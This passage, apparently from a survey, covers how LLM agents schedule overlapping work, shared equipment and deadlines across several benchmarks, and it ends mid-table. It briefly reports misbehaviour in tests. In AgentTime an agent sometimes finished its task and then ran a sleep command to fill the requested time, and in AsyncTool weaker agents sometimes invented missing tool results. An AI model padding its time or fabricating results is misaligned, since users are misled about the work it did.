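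A simplified version of the problems separates these errors from scheduling by removing the map and giving the model only the subtasks, their durations and dependencies, the unattended delays between them and the number of cooks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always produced valid schedules, which averaged about 2% longer than the best a solver found. Qwen3-Max-Preview's schedules were about 13% longer than the best, and roughly a fifth were invalid. The leading models of 2025 could therefore overlap tasks almost perfectly when they were given the structure of the problem.

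Adding a second cook made successful plans much faster, but a third helped little because only two cooks can chop at once. With the basic prompt, however, Claude Opus 4.1's plans became slower relative to the size of the order as the team grew, and its cooks spent less of their time working. Zhang, Ma and colleagues call this "false parallelism", where one cook works while the others wait.

They also let the models plan a batch of actions, observe the result and then plan the next batch. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 96% of the easy orders in the subset used for this test, compared with 55% of those in the full set with the reasoning prompt. GPT-5's completion rate changed little on easy orders, fell on medium ones and rose on hard ones, but its cooks were busy for a smaller share of the time at every difficulty. Planning in batches may leave some cooks idle at the end of each batch, although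 the different sets of orders could also explain part of the change.

### Overlapping tool calls

Agents that work with software can also save time by overlapping tasks. If a user asks for tomorrow's weather and a recipe, the agent can send both searches at once. But if the recipe should suit the weather, the agent has to wait for the forecast before searching for a recipe.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TPS-Bench*, built 200 such requests around 141 tools for jobs like web search, maps and calendars. The easy requests combine up to five loosely related subtasks, and the hard ones have up to 50 with strict dependencies. In each turn, the model sends one or more calls and then receives the results. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges what share of the subtasks the agent completed. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of people. The results on the hard requests were:

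| Model | Subtasks completed (%) | Turns | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 64.7 | 35.0 | 218 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.0 | 6.0 | 343 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7 | 3.1 | 226 |
| Kimi-K2 | 52.3 | 19.7 | 217 |
| GPT-4o | 45.1 | 2.5 | 77 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.4 | 1.1 | 171 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.8 | 2.4 | 42 |

GLM-4.5 made its calls one after another and completed the most. GPT-4o sent many calls together and finished in about a third of the time, but completed far less. QwQ-32B had no unnecessary pauses because it usually sent all its calls in a single turn, even those that needed the results of others.

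Qwen3-32B completed more than Kimi-K2 in less than a sixth of the turns, so the differences between models do not prove that overlap lowers completion. The number of turns is also a poor measure of time. DeepSeek-R1 took longer over 6 turns than GLM-4.5 did over 35, since total time also depends on how long each model reasons and how fast its servers are.

In a better test, which holds the model constant, Xu and colleagues had four models handle the hard requests both with their usual parallel calls and with one call at a time. Calling one at a time generally took more time and tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, the average time rose from 362 to 424 seconds. Completion improved somewhat, rising from 63.1% to 71.8% for GLM-4.5. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra reasoning between calls, which gives the model another chance to work out what depends on what. If they are right, some of the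 sequential agent's waiting is useful because it helps the agent avoid misjudgments.

An agent that judged dependencies correctly would not need that protection. *ParaAgent* (2026) compared small models of the same size on tasks with many tools. Sending calls in parallel without regard to dependencies worked no better than using ReAct, which makes one call at a time. A model trained to build a dependency graph and run only independent calls together did 12.2 percentage points better, with the largest advantage on tasks that needed several tools.

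Training can also make a model faster and more successful. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 100 requests, rewarding it for completing tasks and for working in parallel. Its completion rate on the hard requests rose from 26.8% to 33.1%, and its average time fell from 42 to 36 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied both the reward and the final scores, so part of the improvement could come from learning to produce answers that Gemini scores highly.

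In these experiments the agent sends a set of calls and receives the results before it acts again. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead delayed the results, so the agent had to decide what to do while it waited. The agent received two or three separate tasks at once and could make only one call per reply. For example, it could request a file comparison for one task, move on to a calculation for another, and return to the first task later.

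Stronger models tended to work on another task during the delay, while weaker ones often continued the same task before the result arrived and sometimes made up the missing information. Some small models switched tasks often but lost track of what they had done or used a tool from the wrong task.

GPT-4.1, the best of the 19 models, completed every task correctly in only 38% of the combinations, and GPT-5 did so in 31%. When Shi and colleagues used a delay of two turns, GPT-4.1 fell to 26% and DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 29% to 15%, although Qwen-Max rose from 26% to 31%. Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong argument in a call, also lower these scores, so they don't measure only how well the models handle overlapping tasks.

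### Agents in 2026

Newer models overlap work better, most clearly when the tasks and their dependencies are explicit. They now routinely send several tool calls at once. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2026 on tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. The models averaged about 60 tool calls in 15 turns, or four calls per turn. When they could also run code, one short program often replaced a long series of calls, and the average number of turns fell to 10. But the models were still unreliable, and without code none completed more than 59% of the tasks in all three attempts.

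Some of the remaining idle time comes from the software around the model. Most agents follow a cycle like ReAct's, so they cannot take in new information while they are thinking. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) replaced this cycle with simultaneous processes that share parts of their memory. Qwen 3.x models could then watch video, play games and monitor events while doing other work, without special training for those tasks. A model that waits in an ordinary agent program may therefore be able to overlap tasks more than the program allows.

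Another way to overlap work is to divide it among several copies of a model. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested this on large programming tasks and measured the quality of the final program. With GPT-5.6 Sol, parallel subagents raised the average score only slightly. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, a single agent stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests, while an agent with subagents reached 77%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer before stopping when alone than with subagents. Some of the benefit of working in parallel may therefore come from not stopping too soon.

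Agents can also wait needlessly when users ask them to work for a set time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on a task for a full set period, from one minute to 60 hours, and do it as well as they could. GPT-6 Astra kept to time best, finishing within 5% of the requested duration in 63% of its runs. In 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed and could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep.

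## Exclusive resources, and what agents do when a tool is occupied

An agent that fills its waiting time with other work will eventually need a tool that is already in use. It then has to know which action is using the tool, when that action will end, and whether the tool becomes free by itself. In the dinner example, the oven is free at minute 20 because removing the fish takes no time. In a more realistic kitchen, the cooked fish occupies the oven until the cook removes it, which requires free hands and somewhere to put it.

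In open-loop planning, the model has to keep track of everything itself. With step-by-step feedback, the environment reports what is in the oven now, but the agent still has to work out when the oven will be free and what to do until then. The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of things cooking. If a delay lasts *d* steps and *n* timers can run at once, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues estimate that the delays multiply the number of states by (*d* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>. With three-step delays, that is a factor of 16 for two pans and 256 for four.

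Simulated environments usually reject an action that needs an occupied tool, but the agent still has to find another action it can take. In TimeArena, GPT-4 completed fewer cooking tasks when it had only one pot, one fryer and one oven, even though the environment rejected such actions.

### The Robotouille kitchen

Robotouille tests this ability in more detail. A robot moves between tables, cutting boards, stoves, fryers and sinks, and can hold only one item at a time. It can cut, cook or fry at a station only if the station contains a single item.

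The simulator has two main sets of ten tasks, each in ten randomly arranged kitchens. In the synchronous set, the robot assembles sandwiches and burgers from ingredients that need no cooking, though some need cutting. The shortest plans take 10 to 63 steps. In the asynchronous set, meat starts raw and some orders include fries, onion rings or soup. The shortest plans for this set take 19 to 82 steps. The longest order is a soup, a burger, a chicken sandwich and onion rings, all on separate tables.

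Cooking has a delayed effect. When the robot starts to cook a piece of chicken, the simulator marks it as cooking and, after a set number of steps, as cooked. The robot can do something else in the meantime, but the chicken has to stay on the stove. Filling a pot and boiling water also continue without the robot, whereas the robot must perform several actions to cut something.

The limit of 1.5 times the minimum number of steps leaves little room for mistakes. For a sandwich that takes at least 20 steps, the robot has 10 to spare, and it can easily use them up by moving a misplaced item back and forth.

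Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested four models from 2024. These are the percentages of successful runs, where "with estimates" means that the model also wrote down the expected state of the kitchen before each action:

| Model | Synchronous: open-loop | With estimates | Step-by-step feedback | Asynchronous: open-loop | With estimates | Step-by-step feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 14 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
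| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feedback helped GPT-4o a great deal but did little for the weaker models. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with feedback on the synchronous tasks because it tried to make the dish from the worked example in its prompt.

GPT-4o's 11 asynchronous successes were all on tasks to make sandwiches, a burger with fries, or the simplest soup. Only one used the fewest possible steps, compared with 55% of its synchronous successes. The agent spent some of the extra steps waiting for food to cook. Runs in which it prioritized unattended work succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 6% for the others, although it may have prioritized better on tasks that were already easier.

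The asynchronous tasks are also longer and use more equipment, so the gap between 47% and 11% does not measure the effect of delays alone. In a more direct test, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cooking instant in the first three asynchronous tasks, and GPT-4o succeeded in 16 of 30 runs instead of 9. Delays therefore seem to make the tasks harder, but the agent still failed in almost half of the runs without them.

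### Legal moves that lead nowhere

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's failed runs by their main cause. Breaking the rule of one item per station accounted for 53.4% of asynchronous failures and 24.5% of synchronous ones. The synchronous tasks use only the cutting board for preparation, while the asynchronous ones also need stoves, fryers and sinks, so the agent can break the rule at more stations. In the synchronous tasks, the agent more often misunderstood the goal, for example by leaving out an ingredient or forgetting to cut it.

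One order in Robotouille was for soup with three cut onions. The agent was holding an onion at a cutting board that already had one on it, and it stacked the second onion on top so that it could cut them together. That would work in a real kitchen, but the robot in Robotouille cannot cut anything while the board holds two items. The simulator still allows stacking because sandwiches require it.

In another run, the robot needed to cook chicken, but every stove was occupied, one of them by a slice of bread that the recipe did not need. The robot picked up the bread, which left it without a free hand for the chicken. It then put the bread back on the stove to free its hands, and repeated the cycle. Putting the bread on a table would have solved the problem. This version of the agent received the rules again before every action, and each move followed one of them, the first by clearing the station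 and the second by emptying the robot's hands.

Failed runs often contained such loops. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted repeated transitions, in which the agent makes the same change to the kitchen again. Most successful runs had none. Among failed runs, the lower quartile for repeated transitions was about twice as high on asynchronous tasks as on synchronous ones, and the upper quartile was 56% higher. About 84% of failed asynchronous runs ended with more than half the length of the shortest plan still to go, including a quarter that ended further from the goal than they began.

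The agent recovered from a mistake in 21 of the 52 asynchronous runs that failed because it broke the kitchen's rules, but in 9 of those 21 it later repeated the mistake. In the synchronous tasks, it recovered in 10 of 17 such runs and repeated the mistake in only one. Even after recovering, the agent could still run out of steps, because the extra steps counted towards the limit.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave the agent a fuller explanation of the rules on the first three asynchronous tasks, which should have helped if it simply had not understood them. Failures from the station rule fell from 8 to 4, but failures from misreading the state of the kitchen rose from 5 to 7. For example, the agent often assumed that any meat on a stove was already cooked. Successes rose from 9 to 12 of 30 runs, which is not statistically significant. A better grasp of one rule seems to have let some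 runs continue until they failed for another reason.

The agent also struggled when the kitchen changed unexpectedly. In one experiment on the synchronous tasks, a cut ingredient could become uncut again, at most once per run. GPT-4o's successes with the lettuce sandwich fell from 8 of 10 to 1 of 10. It mostly succeeded when the change happened right after cutting, while the lettuce was still on the board and it could continue cutting. The step limit may explain part of the fall, since a later change forces the robot to carry the lettuce back to the board.

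Other prompting methods brought small gains. Using Plan Like a Graph at every step raised asynchronous success from 11% to 13%. Reflexion, which gave the agent one extra attempt, raised it to 17%, though the extra attempt may have helped as much as the written reflection.

### Scheduling or bookkeeping?

The bread on the stove was not cooking, so waiting would not have freed the stove. Failures like this are more about misplaced objects than about the timing of jobs that compete for a tool. Robotouille's station errors include both kinds, and the 53.4% figure does not separate them.

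Zhang and colleagues criticize the benchmark on similar grounds. They had four models from 2025 and 2026 plan its ten asynchronous tasks directly, and none of the models solved any. Many plans failed at the first or second step because they used a table before moving the robot to it, or picked something up without establishing that the robot's hand was empty. Others relied on a pot already being on the right table, or gave a single command to cook chicken where the simulator required three. Zhang and colleagues point out that a plan that did one thing at a time would have failed in the same way. Leaving the schedule to a solver hardly helped, with success rates of 0% and 17.5% for two versions.

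This criticism applies most directly to open-loop planning, where GPT-4o had also succeeded only 1% of the time. An agent with step-by-step feedback is told where the robot is and what it is holding. GPT-4o still broke the station rule repeatedly with this feedback, so missing information cannot fully explain the violations.

*NL Schedule* (2026) found a similar split between details and overall planning when it tested nine models on 240 scheduling problems from real-world material. The models had trouble with "procedure grounding", or tying the schedule to the procedures in the description, but the more advanced ones were good at overall planning.

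### Robo Challenge

Zhang and colleagues built Robo Challenge to test scheduling without making the model track the robot's movements or the positions of objects. It keeps the cooking from Robotouille. The model receives the items, the steps each one needs, the duration of every action and the capacity of every station. Grilling takes 10 seconds, frying 8, cutting 3 and stacking 1. The model writes a complete plan in which each line gives a start time, an action, an item and a duration. Unless the task lists robots, no action needs a worker, so the plan can overlap actions that one person couldn't do at the same time.

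One burger order shows what remains difficult. The fish and the potato both need frying, but the fryer holds only one item, and the potato must be cut first. Gemini 3 Flash started frying the fish and cutting the potato at second 0. When the potato was ready at second 3, the model put it in the fryer, although the fish needed the fryer until second 8. The simulator rejected the plan. Waiting five seconds would have resolved the conflict. A correct plan finishes the order in 25 seconds.

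The 140 tasks form seven groups of 20. Two are the easy and medium levels, and each of the five hard groups emphasizes a different difficulty:

- *Station* tasks have many items competing for limited stations.
- *Temporal* tasks restrict the time between actions, beyond simple precedence.
- *Multi-agent* tasks require a robot for every action.
- *Optimization* tasks require a choice of dishes that fits the deadline and the available ingredients.
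- *High-speedup* tasks contain many actions that can run in parallel.

As before, a plan counts as correct only if it is valid and as short as possible. The table shows the results of direct planning, averaged over four models. The fourth column gives the time needed to do every step in sequence divided by the shortest makespan, so a higher number means more opportunity for overlap.

| Group | Average items | Shortest makespan (seconds) | Sequential time ÷ shortest | Correct plans (%) |
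|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.7 | 13.2 | 1.24 | 97.5 |
| Medium | 5 | 18.8 | 1.84 | 71.2 |
| Temporal | 8 | 29.0 | 2.22 | 53.8 |
| Station | 10 | 25.0 | 3.52 | 28.8 |
| Multi-agent | 10 | 39.1 | 2.33 | 17.5 |
| High-speedup | 17 | 24.0 | 6.88 | 6.2 |
| Optimization | 7 | 24.8 | 2.00 | 3.8 |

The models could handle a few items but did badly on most of the hard tasks. In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues give a range of 3.8% to 28.8% for the hard groups, but this leaves out the higher temporal score. In the multi-agent tasks, the model must reserve both a station and a robot for each action, and a plan fails if either is already busy. Qwen3.6 35B planned 59.3% of all tasks correctly, GPT-5-mini 46.4%, Gemini 3 Flash 40.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 12.9%.

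These scores understate how well the models share stations. Of all outputs, 34.6% were not readable plans, and another 25.5% were readable but wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the wrong plans to double-booked stations, but this category must also include any valid plans that were slower than necessary, since they list no other category for them. Double-booking therefore caused at most about a quarter of all answers to fail. The breakdown combines all seven groups, so it does not show how often the models double-booked a station in the station tasks.

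The descriptions were clear enough, since the same models reached 98.8% when they only had to formalize the task for a solver. The models had difficulty writing the schedule. Robo Challenge shows that conflicts over stations occur even when everything is in the right place.

### Later gains on Robotouille

With newer models and better support, agents have done much better in the original Robotouille kitchen. Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026), in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, gave the agent a structured record of the kitchen and of its own moves. Their system, GiG (short for Graph-in-Graph), works as follows:

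1. A program turns each observation into a graph of objects and their relations, such as a slice of cheese on a table.
2. A small neural network converts the graph into a list of numbers, so that similar kitchens get similar numbers.
3. The system links these states by the actions between them. If the agent returns to an earlier state, the system adds a warning about the loop to the prompt.
4. The system lists every valid action with the state it would produce.
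5. In the version with memory, it also looks for a similar state in 50 earlier successful runs and shows the model what happened next.

The language model then chooses the next action. In the bread case, the warning would show that the robot was back where it had started, and the list would show that returning the bread leaves the stove occupied.

These are the percentages of successful asynchronous runs:

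| Model | ReAct | GiG | GiG with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 31 | 72 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 59 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 66 | 66 |

Even with plain ReAct, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 60%, far above GPT-4o's 11%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Li and colleagues allowed three times the smallest possible number of steps instead of the original 1.5 times. For a sandwich with cheese and chicken, the shortest plan takes about 21 steps, so the original limit is about 31. With its memory, GiG made this sandwich in all ten kitchens using Qwen3-235B, but it took 35 steps on average, so some of those runs would have failed under the original limit.

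Comparisons within the table are safer, since every method had the same limit. ReAct with Qwen3-235B succeeded on the synchronous tasks 74% of the time. A version with only the loop warnings reached 90%, one with only the list of outcomes reached 80%, and one with only earlier successes reached 95%. These versions also used the structured record, so the warnings may not account for the whole gain to 90%. Still, the result fits the idea that many agents fail because they do not notice they are stuck in a loop.

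The record also protected the agent from faulty observations. When Li and colleagues randomly added an item to the description or removed one every five steps, ReAct's synchronous success rate fell from 74% to 62%, while GiG's stayed at 93%. GiG corrects its graph as new observations arrive, but ReAct leaves the mistaken observations in its context.

Part of GiG's advantage comes from information that an agent may not have elsewhere. GiG takes the list of outcomes from the simulator's rules, and its remembered runs cover the same ten types of order in other kitchens. Long orders also remain difficult. With Qwen3-235B, GiG completed the 82-step order in only one of ten kitchens, with or without memory.

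### Cars and machines in REALM-Bench

Cars, drivers and factory machines raise the same problems as stoves. *REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) contains eleven planning scenarios, including airport transfers, a wedding and the construction of a data center. In one, three cars with two passenger seats each have to take four people to an airport. The best plan uses two full cars, which drive 87 km in total. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both put two passengers in one car and the other two in separate cars, for a total of 123 km. These plans were feasible, since every passenger arrived on time and no car was overfull, but they used more driving than necessary.

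In another scenario, two cars must collect wedding guests, a gift and some clothes before the photographs at 3 p.m. In a harder version, a road closes during the trip. The planner then has to track where each car is, because the closure affects only cars that have yet to use the road. Geng and Chang argue that language models struggle with this because they are stateless, meaning they keep no record from one call to the next. A program can supply that record in the prompt, as GiG does, but the model still has to use it correctly.

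*REALM-Bench* also has 418 job-shop problems. Half of them add disruptions such as machine breakdowns and power cuts, which force the planner to revise a schedule already under way. The largest problems have 200 jobs and 50 machines. If every job visits every machine once, each machine has 19,900 pairs of operations that must not overlap. Across all 50 machines, that is nearly a million pairs, compared with the roughly 700 constraints in SCHEDBench's job-shop problems.

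### A simulator that blocks invalid choices

An agent can also build such a schedule one job at a time, with a program checking each choice. Jadhav, Deelman and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling*, using o4-mini and Claude 3.7 to schedule jobs on a simulated supercomputer.

The machine has 256 nodes, which are separate computers, and 2,048 GB of memory. Each job needs a set number of nodes and amount of memory, and keeps them until it ends. Whenever a job arrives or finishes and there is work to schedule, the model receives information on what is free, what is running and what is waiting. It can start a job, fit in a smaller job early, or wait. The simulator carries out valid choices and rejects invalid ones, explaining why in plain language, for example because the job would exceed the available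 memory. The explanation goes into a scratchpad, a running record of the model's reasoning and choices that it receives at the next decision.

The resulting schedules were often good. With 80 to 100 jobs of mixed sizes, both models completed about 1.4 times as many jobs per unit of time as a scheduler that takes jobs in order of arrival. The optimization software OR-Tools used the machine more fully, but its jobs waited longer. When the jobs were small and undemanding, the models had little advantage, and o4-mini distributed waiting time notably less fairly.

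Claude 3.7 took about 700 seconds in total to make its decisions for 100 mixed jobs, and o4-mini took about 4,000. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the method does not yet suit systems that must respond immediately.

They also describe the method as excelling at constraint satisfaction, but that result comes from the simulator. Even a program that picked jobs at random would never overload the machine if the simulator rejected every invalid choice. Judging the models themselves would require knowing how often they tried to start a job that did not fit, but the published count of calls to the models includes only those that successfully started a job.

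Blocking guarantees that every executed action obeys the rules the simulator checks at that moment, but the agent may still make no progress. On the supercomputer, an agent that doesn't know what to do next can wait, because running jobs finish and release their nodes on their own. The jobs have no deadlines, so it can start the rest later. In Robotouille, the bread occupies the stove until the robot moves it, and the agent can use up its steps on other moves that the simulator accepts.

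Blocking also doesn't ensure that every job gets its turn. Suppose a job needs 128 nodes while small jobs keep arriving. If the agent gives each node to a small job as soon as the node is free, the 128 nodes that the large job needs may never be free at once. Each of these choices is valid under the limits on nodes and memory. To prevent the delay, the simulator would also need to limit how long a job may wait.

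## Deadlines and maximum delays

Precedence rules and exclusive resources can only push an action later. If the potatoes are not chopped yet or the fish is still in the oven, the cook can wait and try again. Deadlines and maximum delays set a latest time for an action, so waiting can break them.

Because of these limits, an action can be valid when it starts and still ruin the plan. In the one-oven dinner, a cook who starts washing up at minute 15 will still be at the sink when it is time to plate the fish, so it is better to wait.

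The greedy strategy that works in TimeArena can therefore fail when a plan has maximum delays. The agent has to work backwards from the later action to find when the earlier one may safely end.

### Two recipes at once

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Haste Makes Waste*, tested this directly with Recipe2Plan, a benchmark of 65 pairs drawn from 29 recipes on Instructables, a website of how-to guides. The agent has to finish both recipes in a pair as quickly as possible. Each recipe has about 13 actions, three or four of which leave the cook free, and about three maximum delays, which average 2.7 minutes. Three graduate students with cooking experience marked the constraints, and GPT-4o estimated the durations and the maximum delays.

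The prompt gives the durations, the maximum delays and the actions the cook may interrupt. The model has to infer which actions run unattended, which must wait for others, and which need the oven, stove or microwave. It writes down these conclusions, then chooses one action at a time and gives each a start time and a duration. After each action, the environment reports the time, the tools in use and when the unattended actions will end.

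If the agent attempts an impossible action, the environment returns the reason and lets the agent choose again, up to ten times in a run. Breaking a maximum delay ends the run immediately. This rule is strict but reasonable, because the agent can postpone an action that is not yet possible but cannot undo a missed limit, such as food going cold before it is served.

Wu and colleagues ran every pair both with and without the maximum delays. These are GPT-4o's success rates in percent:

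| Condition | Without maximum delays | With maximum delays |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop planning | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Step-by-step feedback | 90.8 | 21.5 |
| Feedback, with the correct constraints supplied | 95.4 | 27.7 |
| The same, with instructions to ignore speed | not tested | 49.2 |

Without maximum delays, feedback corrected nearly all of GPT-4o's mistakes. Many of its open-loop plans had the cook doing two hands-on jobs at once, which the environment would have rejected with an explanation. With maximum delays, the agent completed only 14 of the 65 pairs even with feedback. Qwen2.5-32B fell similarly from 80% to 15%, and Llama-3.1-70B from 72% to 14%.

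Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs of recipes. Overlapping the recipes in each pair saves a lot of time, but obeying the maximum delays means giving up some of that saving. The results therefore show what happens when speed and time limits conflict, but provide little evidence of how often they conflict in ordinary cooking.

### Faster than a plan that works

Wu and colleagues measured speed by comparing each run with a reference plan from a search program. This plan always obeys the constraints but may not be the fastest one that does. Efficiency is the time saved by overlapping actions, divided by the total length of the unattended actions. If a run fails, the comparison covers only the steps the agent completed.

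GPT-4o was 78% as efficient as the reference without maximum delays and 110% as efficient with them, so in the second case it overlapped steps more than a plan that obeyed the rules. Part of this increase arises because the reference has to leave the cook idle more often when there are maximum delays.

The published averages also show that failed runs were faster on average than successful ones. GPT-4o's relative efficiency averages 109.5% over all runs, but 20.5% if failed runs count as zero. Since 21.5% of runs succeeded, the successful ones must have averaged about 95% of the reference's efficiency, and the failed ones about 113% before they stopped.

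One failed run involved vada, an Indian fritter. Blending, slicing, mixing and shaping the ingredients takes 24 minutes. Heating the oil takes 5 minutes, and frying must start within 5 minutes of the oil getting hot. GPT-4o heated the oil at the start so it could do other work in the meantime. The oil was hot at minute 5, so frying had to start by minute 10, but the fritters needed at least 14 more minutes of preparation. Wu and colleagues note that oil left on the heat this long could also catch fire.

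Heating the oil first made the plan certain to fail, although the stove was free and this step did not depend on any earlier one. Working backwards from the frying gives the correct time to start. Frying cannot begin before minute 24, so the oil should be hot no earlier than minute 19, and the cook should turn on the stove no earlier than minute 14. In the reference plan, the cook waits to do so until the other preparations are nearly finished.

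### What the other conditions rule out

Broken maximum delays ended about 70% of GPT-4o's runs, nearly all of its failures, even when Wu and colleagues told it which actions depend on others, which tools they need, and which are unattended. The prompt stated the maximum delays in every version of the test, so missing information was not the main problem. GPT-4o completed only four more pairs with this help than without it, a difference that could be chance. On its own, it was good at inferring dependencies and tools, scoring about 90 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and invented constraints. It scored 76 for recognizing unattended actions.

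The agent might also have had trouble finding a valid next action, so Wu and colleagues added a list of every action that could start at that point. GPT-4o then chose valid actions more often, but its success rate barely changed. The list does not include the later consequences of each action. For instance, heating the oil is a valid choice at the start of the vada recipe.

To test whether GPT-4o failed because it was trying to save time, the prompt told it to ignore speed, finish one recipe before starting the other, and put the time limits first. It completed 32 pairs instead of 18, and the average share of actions it carried out rose from 61% to 86%. Trying to save time clearly caused some of the failures. But compared with giving GPT-4o the correct constraints alone, the added instruction reduced the number of failed pairs only from 47 to 33, or by about 30%. Unless the model kept overlapping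 the recipes despite the instruction, most of the failures need another explanation.

The same problem can arise within a single recipe. Wu and colleagues give the example of a baked potato, where the cook melts butter for one minute, makes decorative cuts in the potato for ten, and then pours the butter over it. The butter must be poured within two minutes of melting, so following the written order breaks the limit even when there is nothing else to cook. The cook can meet the limit by melting the butter during the last minute of cutting. The models' prompt demonstrated how to avoid this problem.

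Wu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is global planning, the ability to judge how an action affects the rest of the schedule. Two smaller experiments support this. In the first, they returned 20 failed plans to GPT-4o and o1-mini with detailed criticism of each whole plan, including every broken time limit. After up to ten rounds, each model had repaired only three.

In the second test, the models tried to make 18 working plans faster. GPT-4o broke 8 of the plans and o1-mini broke 10. The plans that still worked were slightly less efficient on average than before.

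### Conditions on order and state

Some constraints can create similar traps without setting a time limit. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) adds conditions on the states that a plan passes through to puzzles from five planning environments. A condition may have to hold throughout the plan, at some point, during at most one stretch, or before or after something else. For example, if one event has to come before another, an agent that brings about the second too soon cannot repair the plan later.

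In one puzzle, an agent in a building has to reach a red ball, which normally takes four actions. Under the added conditions, a green door must stay locked, the agent must be in room 1 at some point, and a purple box must be in room 3 at that moment or later. These conditions lengthen the shortest plan to 14 actions, because the agent has to carry the box and go around through other doors.

A program generates these puzzles, calculates the length of the shortest valid plan and checks the models' answers. Mantenoglou and colleagues tested models on puzzles with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 constraints. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of the puzzles with one constraint. Its score fell to 30% with three constraints, 26% with five, 10% with seven and zero with ten. GPT-5 also did worse as the number of constraints rose. With ten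 constraints, most models usually failed to find any valid plan.

This decline reflects longer plans as well as the difficulty of looking ahead. The program chooses constraints that rule out the shortest plan for the original puzzle, so more constraints usually mean longer plans and more chances for ordinary mistakes. In the puzzle with the red ball, o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put it down in front of a door, where there was no room. Only DeepSeek-R1's plan failed because it violated a constraint, the one about the box.

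*SafeMind* (2025) compares time limits with other constraints more directly. It includes 750 household tasks with explicit safety instructions, which require the agent to keep something true throughout the task, do one action before another, or act within a certain number of steps. For example, the agent may have to pour oil into the pan no more than two steps after turning on the stove.

These are the percentages of tasks in which agents based on GPT-4o broke no constraint, as judged by GPT-4:

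| Agent | Condition throughout | Order of actions | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 82.8 | 84.4 | 78.8 |
| Plan-and-Act | 89.6 | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| LLM-Planner | 84.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
| ProgPrompt | 62.4 | 64.4 | 50.0 |
| MLDT | 48.0 | 44.4 | 20.4 |
| SafeMindAgent | 95.6 | 98.0 | 84.0 |

Time windows were hardest for every agent, but the gap varied widely. ReAct, which reasons before each action, did only 4 to 6 percentage points worse on them. The gap was larger for Plan-and-Act and LLM-Planner, which first write a general plan and then turn it into detailed actions. *SafeMind* attributes this larger gap partly to counting mistakes and partly to the change in scale between the general plan and the detailed actions. "Pour the oil" is one step in a general plan, but it can become several actions when the agent has to find the bottle, pick it up and open it. MLDT, which breaks the task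 down at more levels than the others, did worst.

SafeMindAgent checks the finished list of actions against the instruction before running any of them, and sends the list back for correction if it breaks a constraint. Adding this check to an otherwise identical agent raised the overall score on these tasks from 78.5% to 92.5%. Unlike the environment in Recipe2Plan, the check can catch a broken time window while the agent can still change its earlier actions. The tasks are also simpler than those in Recipe2Plan, because the agent is not trying to finish two jobs as fast as possible.

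### Newer models

All the models in the Recipe2Plan experiments date from 2024, so GPT-4o's 21.5% is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Later tests suggest that agents handle time limits better, though time limits in large problems are still difficult. In Robo Challenge, for example, the small models that Zhang and colleagues tested got just over half of the temporal tasks right.

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) found that, without extra constraints, GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a conventional planning program. GPT-5's decline in LexiCon therefore does not come from a general inability to plan, although LexiCon is also harder because its tasks call for the shortest plan.

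The data company Labelbox tested models of the same generation on schedules that combine time limits with shared resources (*Announcing R-ConstraintBench*). On artificial problems, o3 produced feasible schedules most often, with GPT-5 close behind. GPT-5 led on a more realistic task about moving a data center. No model consistently produced feasible schedules in the most complex realistic cases.

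### When thinking takes time

Most of these simulations stop the clock while the model thinks, though a real oven would keep heating. *PACE* (2026) adds the model's thinking time to the robot's action time in the Robotouille kitchen. Its model produces about 150 tokens a second, and the robot takes four seconds to handle an object, so 600 tokens of reasoning take about as long as the action. Reasoning longer to find a faster schedule may therefore take as much time as the schedule saves.

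The program around the model can cause delays too. In *Engagement Process* (2026), an agent tutors a student while food cooks. An ordinary agent program notifies the model that the food is ready only after the model finishes the current tutoring problem, which may be too late. Checking at regular intervals shortens the delay, but each check takes time and the food can still become ready between checks. A better schedule alone would not remove the delay, but alerting the model as soon as the food is ready does.

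To meet a real deadline, an agent also needs some idea of how long its own work takes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in AgentTime with 222 tasks, including science questions, programming and research. This table shows how closely three models kept to a requested working time, where "on time" means within 5%. The last column shows how much longer agents worked on the same task when asked for 16 times as much time:

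| Model | On time (%) | Early (%) | Late (%) | Increase in working time |
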